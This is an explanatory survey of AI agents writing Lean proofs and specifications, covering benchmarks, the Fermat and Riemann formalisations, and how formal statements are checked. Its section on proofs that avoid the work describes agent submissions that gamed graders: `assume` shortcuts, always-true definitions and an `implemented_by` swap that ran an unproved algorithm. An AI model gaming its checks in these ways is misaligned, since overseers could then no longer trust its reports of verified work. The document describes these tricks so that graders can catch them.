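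A cheaper model can prove most of the theorems. When GPT-6 Luna tried all 1,325 first and Opus 5.5 took over the failures, Luna proved 1,146 and Opus proved the rest. The recorded cost was $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone.

A successful Lean proof here depends on the translation too. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the Rust original. They checked 658 of the translated specifications against the benchmark's tests and examined 211 others in different ways, and found no errors. The remaining 138 had neither check. They say they don't yet know how well the results will carry over to customers' software, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

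### Whole repositories

Competition problems are short programs, but most real software consists of many parts that depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 Lean projects with a total of 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. The projects are based on real repositories, including cryptographic code, a smart contract and standard Python libraries. In the main test, an agent has 90 minutes to write every function in a project and prove every specification.

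The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the second most, with eight. Ye and colleagues count only complete projects as successes, because the agent's code may violate a specification that was left unproved.

In a project about a smart contract that works like a piggy bank, every agent proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same six. The 17 concern a single use of the contract, such as a rule that only the owner can break the bank open. The other six concern every state that the contract can reach after any sequence of transactions. To prove those, an agent must find an invariant that holds throughout the contract's history, which is much harder than finding one for a simple loop.

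Successful agents built their own libraries of helper lemmas. In the median completed project, these lemmas contained almost three quarters of the lines of proof, and most projects used the same lemma for several specifications. Other agents got stuck on problems they had created. In a project on polynomial arithmetic, Opus 4.8 wrote a function slightly differently from the reference definition, then needed a lemma to show that the two always agree. It left attempts at this lemma in 16 files. It could have avoided the problem by copying the reference definition.

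Letting agents choose the code can also make proofs much easier. One task is to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but hard to prove correct. Three of the four agents instead wrote a program that tries every possible assignment. They proved all 19 specifications for it, compared with 12 when they had to use the reference program. As with lean-zip, the specifications don't cover speed, so they allow a program that is practical only for small inputs. With 20 workers and 20 jobs, it would have to try more than two quintillion assignments.

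Ten of the projects were not completed by any agent, even in an easier test that supplied the code. Newer models may do much better, because these August 2026 results involve older models than the one that solved VeriContest, and some agents were still writing proofs when their time ran out. The project on constructing the real numbers is likely to remain difficult, though, since no agent proved any of its 82 specifications.

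### Specifications that are too weak or impossible

A high score means little if the specifications are wrong. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. *AlgoVeri* cites an analysis by the company Harmonic that found errors in 10% of the specifications in Verina, another Lean benchmark.

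To find weak specifications, Xie and colleagues pair a valid input with a deliberately wrong output and run the postcondition as a program to see whether it rejects the pair. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is missing. The original postcondition also accepted −9 and −8. The researchers use the same method to score the specifications that models write. It works for about 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and people review the rest, such as those that refer to infinitely many values.

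Other specifications are so strong that no program can satisfy them. An agent that fails on one looks incapable when the benchmark is at fault. Ye and colleagues allow an agent to submit a Lean proof that a specification is impossible, that several contradict each other, or that the reference program violates one. During development, the researchers found 38 faulty specifications this way in nine of the projects and corrected them before the main tests. In one case, one specification required a function to accept `=` as padding, while another required it to reject a range of characters that included `=`.

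Trying to prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy and running its postcondition on wrong answers find different faults, so neither method can replace the other. The first misses weak specifications, because they are easy to satisfy, and the second misses specifications that no program can meet.

### Proofs that avoid the work

Benchmarks also have to catch solutions that pass the verifier by using shortcuts or changing the specification. VeriContest uses a Verus option that rejects `assume` and similar shortcuts. Vero's grader copies only the parts that an agent may edit into a clean version of the project, which discards any changes to the specifications. It then rejects proofs that use anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check rejected 368 results, mostly because they used `native_decide`, which is legitimate in Lean but relies on compiled code.

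Some tricks add no axioms. An agent could define "less than or equal to" for a type of number so that it is always true, and then easily prove that any list of those numbers is sorted. The grader therefore checks for suspicious definitions and uses a language model to judge unclear cases.

Ye and colleagues found a subtler trick during development, in a task about shortest paths. The submission defined its function as returning whatever cost satisfies the specification, if one exists, which made it trivial to prove that the function meets the specification. It then used Lean's `implemented_by` feature to run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm instead, without proving anything about that algorithm. Tests on 20,440 graphs found no difference from the reference program, so the algorithm may well have been correct, but the proof was about a different function. A stronger specification wouldn't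 help, because the function's definition would copy that too. Vero's grader now rejects any implementation that uses `implemented_by`.

The judge in *AlgoVeri* also checks whether a solution uses the algorithm named in the task. Its rejections reduced Gemini's Dafny score from 55.8% to 40.3%. Some rejected solutions were cheats, such as an `assume` with a contradiction, but others were correct programs that used a simpler method. Vero would count these correct programs as successes. Because the judge is a language model, the lower score is less certain than the verifier's verdicts.

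## Fermat's Last Theorem: coordinating agents over 29,500 theorems

Some proofs are far too long for one agent to write. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked together for 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the length of Mathlib. Lean could check each piece, but the agents also needed a way to divide the work and track what remained.

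### A known proof in a new form

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book around 1637. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor took a year to repair. The 129-page proof appeared in 1995.

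The agents therefore had to turn a known proof into a form that Lean could check, rather than discover a proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project, begun in 2024, to formalise a more modern proof. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he recalls being 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was right, and writes that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from Claude's version.

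The task was still enormous, because a published proof skips routine steps and cites earlier results. A Lean proof must include those steps, along with proofs of any cited results that Lean's libraries lack. Buzzard estimates that the agents formalised thousands of pages of literature.

The argument is a proof by contradiction. Every n above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so it is enough to rule out those exponents. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a large prime p. These numbers define an equation called a Frey curve:

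y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

Wiles's method shows that the curve is modular, which means that counts of its solutions modulo different primes match the coefficients of a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Work by Mazur shows that the curve also meets a condition required by a theorem of Ribet. Ribet's theorem then produces another modular form, of a kind called level 2. No such form exists, so the original solution can't exist either. Each of these theorems depends on a large body of mathematics that was mostly missing from Mathlib.

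### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic reports that several early attempts made some progress before the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind the platform the agents later used, adds that the agents in these attempts duplicated work. The attempts still contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting generated boilerplate.

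Outlining a long proof with `sorry` placeholders for agents to fill in doesn't work well at a large scale, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). If an agent changes one lemma, Lean must recompile every file that depends on it, and agents working in the same files interfere with each other. A project can instead give each agent a separate copy, but then all the changes have to be merged through one queue.

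The successful run used Prove2Me, an online platform for formalising mathematics, and a harness based on Claude Code. The model was a general-purpose one that Anthropic had not released, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

### A graph of statements

Prove2Me stores each theorem as a card with a formal statement, a description in ordinary language and the Lean imports that the statement requires. The proof goes in a separate file. An agent that needs a theorem imports its statement and never has to compile its proof, so rewriting a proof doesn't force Lean to recheck everything that depends on the theorem.

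A proof can also import cards that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch. It has no gaps of its own and establishes that the theorem holds if the imported statements do. The imported cards are its children, and each child can have a proof-sketch with children of its own. The cards form a dependency graph, in which any agent can find the statements that still need proofs. Once every child is proved, the platform marks the parent as proved too.

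Agents can't edit a card or a proof after submitting it. Otherwise an agent could change a statement that other proofs already rely on.

Agents can also search the ordinary-language descriptions. Formal versions of the same fact can look quite different, and using two of them together may require another proof. Prove2Me therefore instructs agents to search for an existing card before adding a new one, and it credits contributors when other proofs import their statements.

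### An example with two agents

Suppose two agents want to prove that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 6. The first agent starts with this graph:

```
G   6 divides n(n + 1)(n + 2)
├── A   2 divides n(n + 1)(n + 2)
├── B   3 divides n(n + 1)(n + 2)
└── C   if a divides m and b divides m, then ab divides m
```

It writes a proof-sketch of G that imports the other three cards. The sketch uses A and B to establish that 2 and 3 divide the product, then uses C to conclude that 6 does. Lean accepts the sketch even though A, B and C are still open.

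The second agent checks C before anyone tries to prove it. If a, b and m are all 2, then a and b both divide m, but ab is 4, which doesn't divide 2, so C is false. The agent submits a proof of C's negation, and the platform records C as disproved.

The first agent can't edit C, so it adds a card, D, with the extra condition that a and b have no common factor greater than 1. It then writes a new sketch of G from A, B and D. The old sketch is still valid reasoning, but it can never complete the proof because it assumes C, which is false.

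Meanwhile, the second agent can prove B by considering the remainder when n is divided by 3. It doesn't need the proof of A or the sketch of G, and replacing C doesn't affect its work. Once A, B and D have proofs, the platform marks G as proved.

Later, an agent working on a different theorem may need B. If it searches for "three consecutive numbers, multiple of 3", it can find the card and import it. Without the search, it might restate the fact in terms of (n − 1)n(n + 1), and someone would have to prove a link between the two versions.

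Chen and colleagues report a similar case, in which agents formalised a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about networks shaped like high-dimensional cubes. One agent's proof sketch relied on a lemma that a second agent disproved. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

### Checking statements before proving them

In the Fermat run, other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on its proof. Lean checked the proof of the final theorem regardless, but the reviews kept agents from spending hours on a statement that couldn't be proved, or building a large part of the graph on top of it.

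The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes several errors. On Day 9, an agent found that a statement in one branch was false as written. The agents corrected it and finished the branch less than three hours later. On Day 11, a false lemma passed one review, but before anyone had started proving it, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only argued about.

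About an hour and a half before the proof was finished, an agent objected to another lemma that had passed review. The reviewer had assumed that if two maps become equal after multiplication by r, they must have been equal already. This isn't always true. On a 12-hour clock, doubling either 1 o'clock or 7 o'clock gives 2 o'clock. The curves in the proof have points that behave like the 6-hour difference, so two different maps could satisfy the lemma's assumption. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction.

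Reviews could also reveal that a true statement was harder to prove than necessary. On Day 4, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another noticed that the lemma covered a broad class of curves and that its proof would need Ribet's theorem, which the project expected to take months. There was a shortcut if the lemma covered only the Frey curve.

Anthropic doesn't report how many statements the agents reviewed or how many false ones they missed, so we can't tell how reliable the reviews were. The agents' estimates of difficulty were often wrong. On the morning of Day 5, their plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part of the argument, but they finished it that evening.

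### What people supplied

People wrote the goal as a one-line Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers n ≥ 3 and all positive natural numbers a, b and c. According to Anthropic, people wrote no other Lean or mathematics during the run. They offered encouragement and occasionally suggested priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

The agents also built on a great deal of earlier human work. They followed an exposition of Wiles's proof by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, and used Mathlib for basic mathematics. The first steps followed a plan from Buzzard's project, and 106 files are adapted from code in that project and an earlier one, flt-regular. Claude's main argument works for prime exponents of 17 and above. The smaller odd primes all belong to a class for which flt-regular had already proved the theorem.

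For most theorems, people would also have to review some definitions. In an ordinary Prove2Me project, a human organiser must confirm the main theorem, the definitions it uses and the most important lemmas before agents start work. To help organisers who can't read Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the original source translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the organiser compares the translation with the source. Fermat's Last Theorem needs much less of this because its statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. An odd definition of a modular curve, for example, could not have changed the meaning of the final theorem.

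### From 29,511 checks to one

The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of Day 2 and more than 10,000 by Day 6. They proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August, and within seconds the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

The check was still incomplete because Prove2Me had compared each proof only with the statements of its children, so one agent described the result as proved on the platform, "pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled all 29,511 cards elsewhere the next morning and built them as a single Lean project the day after. The final theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and its statement implied Mathlib's own version. `comparator` and a separate proof kernel also accepted the released proof. Buzzard independently compiled the code and ran `comparator`, with the same result.

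### A proof that is hard to maintain

The run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. Anthropic doesn't say how much the run cost. Buzzard, who received £1 million to run the Imperial project for five years, wonders whether the company spent more.

Using the proof also takes a lot of time and computing power. A clean build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. According to Xena, this is nearly 20 times as long as building Mathlib, and even moving from one file to another can be slow.

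About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude how its proof compared with Buzzard's project. Claude listed many reasons why Mathlib would not accept the code. The code is mostly machine-written and has no comments, and more than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines. About 11,700 files change Lean's limits on computation, sometimes removing them.

About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Besides the 29,511 theorems on the graph, the proof has about 533,000 helper lemmas that exist only inside individual proof files. Keeping these files separate let agents work in parallel, but it also caused some of the duplication, because agents often proved the same small fact again.

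Keeping the proof working with current versions of Lean will be a recurring cost, even though agents can make the repairs. An upgrade from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, required changes to 7,620 of the proof files. Of these, 5,672 (nearly a fifth of all the proof files) needed individual repairs.

Many of the intermediate theorems are also narrower than their names suggest, because the agents often proved only the case they needed for the Frey curve. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare selected statements with the published papers. For example, the Lean definition of a modular curve requires matching coefficients, whereas Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define it geometrically. Asher did not find a Lean proof connecting the two, so someone who wants the geometric version would need to supply one. The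 difference doesn't affect Fermat's Last Theorem, and none of the differences Asher investigated turned out to be a mathematical error.

How much these faults matter depends on why somebody wants a formal proof. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that the Fermat code probably has little lasting value. Since hardly anyone doubted the theorem, a formal proof is mainly useful if people can learn from it or use its parts in other work. In a similar case they describe, a company used AI to formalise results about packing spheres in higher dimensions. The researchers already working on the eight-dimensional result rewrote the company's code with help from AI, because they found that cleaning it up was more trouble.

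The Fermat code may still be useful as a reference. Claude suggested that people could use it to develop general versions of the mathematics missing from Mathlib, including modular curves and Galois representations. Buzzard's project is already doing some of this and will continue. The project also aims to produce a document to help people explore the modern proof, which Claude's proof doesn't provide.

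A formal proof that nobody wants to read is much more valuable when the original argument is in doubt. Buzzard worries about gaps in the current literature on the Langlands program, a large area of number theory, and expects similar runs to expose them.

### Smaller projects on consumer subscriptions

Formalising a major theorem doesn't always take billions of tokens. In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude Max subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents coordinated entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days.

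Prove2Me's users have completed other projects in this way. Chen and colleagues compare four of them with an earlier project in which a single organisation ran a very large group of agents:

| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook, earlier project | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 |
| Textbook on bandit algorithms | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
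| Paper on matrix completion | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Theorem in complexity theory | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
| Textbook on linear optimisation | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

The costs aren't directly comparable. The earlier project's figure is an estimate of what its model calls cost, while the others are based on an assumed flat rate of $200 a month for each human contributor, however much the agents used. The later projects also used newer models and formalised different material. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of better models. Doing so would require running the same model with and without Prove2Me.

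The Fermat project comes closer to such a test, because the agents failed without the platform and succeeded with it. DAPLab sees this as evidence that an agent's working environment matters as much as the model. The failed attempts suggest that a strong model wasn't enough, but Anthropic hasn't said how long those attempts ran or whether they used the same model, so the relative importance of the environment and the model is still unclear.

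## The Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's papers: does the formal statement say what is claimed?

The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check against the theorem itself, because it is a single line about whole numbers. Most research theorems involve more complicated objects, so checking that the Lean statement matches the paper's claim takes more work. This became a practical problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once, many with Lean code.

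In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask before believing a result because of its Lean code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof free of tricks that exploit a bug in the proof checker?

Many of OpenAI's papers had not yet had all of these checks when he posted them on 12 November. By 21 November, the Lean community had answered all four questions for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

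### What each question catches

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a definition equivalent to this one:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement compiles and resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, written `ℕ`, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The version that Claude's agents proved requires a, b and c to be positive.

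Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because Lean would reject every attempt. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author made the numbers positive but also added the condition c < a. Then aⁿ alone is larger than cⁿ, so the statement is true and has a very short proof. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement would notice that it was much weaker than Fermat's Last Theorem.

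Answering the second question requires only a computer, but sometimes it has to be a powerful one. When Buzzard first tried to compile the Fermat proof, his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a bigger machine.

The third question may seem redundant, but a familiar name can refer to the wrong thing. This file also compiles:

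```
import Mathlib
namespace Shortcut
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
end Shortcut
```

`True` is a proposition with a one-word proof, `trivial`. Mathlib has its own definition of `RiemannHypothesis`, but inside the `Shortcut` block, Lean uses the definition given there. The theorem's line looks correct, and the proof uses no suspicious axioms. A reader could easily miss such a definition among millions of lines.

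Lean's `comparator` would detect a changed definition of `RiemannHypothesis`, because it compares the theorem in a proof with the one in a separate challenge file. If the challenge file imports only Mathlib, `RiemannHypothesis` in that file can only refer to Mathlib's definition.

The challenge file can come after the proof. One Lean user on the community's Zulip forum suggests extracting it from a finished proof, which gives people a short version of the statement to inspect. An older tool, SafeVerify, does much the same job. But these tools only compare formal statements with each other, so a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language.

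People usually address the fourth question by running several independently written proof checkers on the same proof, since these are unlikely to share a bug.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It says the Lean code covers "many of the proofs" and promises more.

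According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. Most of the problems therefore seem to have led to no published paper. With so many unsuccessful attempts, the method for picking out the correct results matters a great deal, and a proof checker could do this only for results with Lean code. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that OpenAI cautioned that results without a formalisation may contain errors. By 12 November, three papers had been withdrawn from OpenAI's collection because of a sign error, and none had Lean code.

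Buzzard estimates that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. He also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. He doesn't explain the difference, but it may arise because several papers can belong to one result.

Buzzard reports that around 38 of the 290 papers (13%) have Lean code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Some of the code covers only intermediate results, and he has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete.

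One example is Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper claims to prove the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers this corollary an impressive achievement but not the headline result. Checking the corollary in Lean doesn't settle the general conjecture.

Anyone who counted every result with Lean code as verified would therefore be wrong about roughly one in eight, even if all the Lean proofs were valid. Buzzard has no reason to think the others would fail his tests, but nobody had applied the tests systematically when he wrote. OpenAI's repository already has a folder of challenge files for `comparator`, but much of the remaining work is for people who know each field to compare the statements in those files with the papers.

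Formalising the remaining results could be a huge job. The research group Epoch AI cites an earlier proof by an OpenAI model, which resolved a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. The written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalised.

A partial formalisation can still cover the most important claim. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere has the standard sphere's smooth structure. The papers claim infinitely many exceptions. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists. One is enough to disprove the conjecture. By contrast, the Lean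 code for Lech's conjecture does not reach the famous result.

The statement of a disproof needs to be read especially carefully, because a missing hypothesis can make a true conjecture false. Moalla and colleagues' model "disproved" the original Poincaré conjecture because the statement lacked a hypothesis.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the zeta function,

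ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum defines the function when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other complex numbers. The extended function is zero at every negative even number. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. These other zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth estimate.

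Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, a mathematician, worked with Claude to find a proof of the hypothesis, which he released on 20 November 2026. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to ζ but describe primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as primes ending in 7. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports his explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

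With no written proof to read, mathematicians had to judge the result entirely from the code. The main statement was already in Mathlib. In a slightly rearranged form, it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The formal statement is that for any complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. It represents the negative even numbers as −2(n + 1) because n can be 0, which gives −2, the first of them.

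Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that the condition `s ≠ 1` is there because ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction happens to give ζ(1) a value of about −0.977. When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it lacked this condition, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed the problem. If Mathlib's value for ζ(1) had been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample and the statement would have been trivially false. Since the value isn't 0, the condition makes no difference, and Lean can prove the two versions equivalent.

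Experts had therefore found and fixed a possible problem in the statement before anyone had a proof of it. When Alpöge released his code, reviewers only had to check that his theorem used Mathlib's definition.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had answered the mechanical questions by 21 November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four checks of the release's five main theorems:

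| Check | What it rules out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile everything | Code that doesn't work | All 175,187 files compiled |
| List the axioms | Unfinished proofs and extra assumptions | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Run every file through Lean's proof kernel again | Theorems that got into the compiled files without a proper check | All 175,187 accepted |
| Run a second, independently written proof kernel | A bug in Lean's own proof kernel | 1,484,729 declarations checked, no errors |

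None of these checks would have detected the problem in the `Shortcut` file above. To detect that kind of problem, Andrew Sutherland of MIT used a challenge file that contained the five statements and imported only Mathlib. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a comparison tool matched all five to the theorems in Alpöge's code on the day of the release. The tool is part of con-leche, a proof checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. `comparator` later gave the same result.

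Sutherland also confirmed that his 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. An altered copy of Mathlib could change what `riemannZeta` means without changing the text of the statement.

A few of his checks failed at first. Two older checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Another checker reached its step limit on five files and accepted them when he raised the limit. Someone had to read the error messages to know that none of these checkers had rejected the proof.

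On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code, a product of Alpöge's employer, to run their checks of his proof. But the proof checkers are deterministic programs that anyone can run on the same files.

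The joint statement certifies the Riemann hypothesis itself. The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions were new, so people had to read them separately. Each is only a few lines long, but a small change can make one false. For example, one states that every zero of these functions with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. It would be false if it also covered zeros with real part 0, because some of these functions have infinitely many of them. Rubinstein's verification pages quote all five theorems and explain why they have the intended meaning.

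On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a much shorter version, written with Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. The five statements have the same text as before, so nobody had to work out their meaning again. Rubinstein confirmed the next day that the new proof passed all the checks, including those by six proof kernels.

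But the same text may not mean exactly the same thing in both proofs, because they use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland found that some of the lower-level definitions differ. He says that nobody on his side has formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. This is unlikely to be a problem, since Mathlib's reviewers vet its changes, but a reader who wants to be certain has to check for each version that the formal statement says what is claimed.

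### Statements that take thousands of lines

The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. They consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. A formal statement has to define everything on the list, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups.

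In 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification. According to Xena, the proof's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

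He considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, and there would be no valid proof that the list was complete.

This reasoning applies to mistakes that leave a group out, but not to definitions that are too broad. If one of the infinite families were defined so broadly that it included every finite simple group, the theorem would still be true, but trivial. A smaller mistake of the same kind could make the proof somewhat easier without anyone noticing, so someone who understands the groups still has to read the definitions.

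A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Because the conjecture is unproved, the statement lacks even the indirect evidence a proof would give that its definitions are right.

Reading a formal statement takes much less expertise when the definitions are already in a library. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that about ten hours of Lean classes were enough to check confidently that formal versions of the author's own papers were correct. Authors have an advantage in this kind of check because they know exactly what their theorems should say.

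### When Lean checks a different argument

A formal statement can match the paper's theorem even when the formal proof differs from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that a Lean proof may therefore provide no confidence in the written argument it supposedly translates.

In a simple example, ChatGPT was given a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1 and asked to write it in Lean. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this version, which validly proved the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

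The usual repair loop encourages this because the model revises its work until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the statement, so nothing in the loop requires the model to preserve a faulty step.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in one of OpenAI's most important results, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A famous problem is whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof that it can.

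One lemma in the paper solves the equation Nφ = F, where N takes a derivative in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional surface that wraps around. To bound m derivatives of the solution φ, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5.

To see where the difference comes from, write F as a sum of waves, with one wave for each pair of whole numbers k. The paper's argument has three steps:

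- If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m + 4).
- Solving the equation multiplies that wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times |k|^m.
- What remains is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−3, and in two dimensions the sum of these terms over all k is finite.

The Lean proof uses a helper lemma that works with the fourth power instead of the third, so it needs one more derivative. Its bound is weaker than the paper's, which Lean never checked.

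The second, larger difference comes at a later step, where the paper bounds the effect of pressure using a cited result about certain operators. The Lean code proves a different bound without using that result.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Their examples don't count against the main result. If Lean accepts the formal theorem, and it means the same as the paper's main theorem, then the main theorem is true even if the paper's argument has mistakes. The derivative example doesn't reveal a mistake, because the three steps above show that m + 4 derivatives are enough, given a bound that the paper proves earlier.

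The objection is much stronger for the rest of the paper. Someone who wants to use the lemma elsewhere, or to learn the method, has to check the written proof as carefully as any other. OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper, and readers could easily think this includes every lemma. The claim would be accurate if it named the theorems Lean checked.

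More human guidance can bring the Lean proof closer to the paper's. Taylor distinguishes autoformalization, in which a model writes the Lean code with little human input, from semi-autoformalization, in which a person guides the definitions and statements. For a long paper on differential equations, Taylor and collaborators formalise the main parts as separate "checkpoints". This can ensure that the main intermediate results match the paper's, though the argument Lean checks within each part may still differ.

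Alpöge's release avoids the problem altogether, as Torres points out, because there was no written proof for the Lean code to disagree with.

### The limits of automatic translation

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every natural number, n doesn't exist, so r doesn't either.

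The equation x + y = n is such a case, since x = n and y = 0 always work. A Lean translation can hide the problem because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Then n is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts the remark about r, which is undefined in the textbook. For more complicated equations, no program can always determine whether r exists, and therefore whether a faithful translation is possible.

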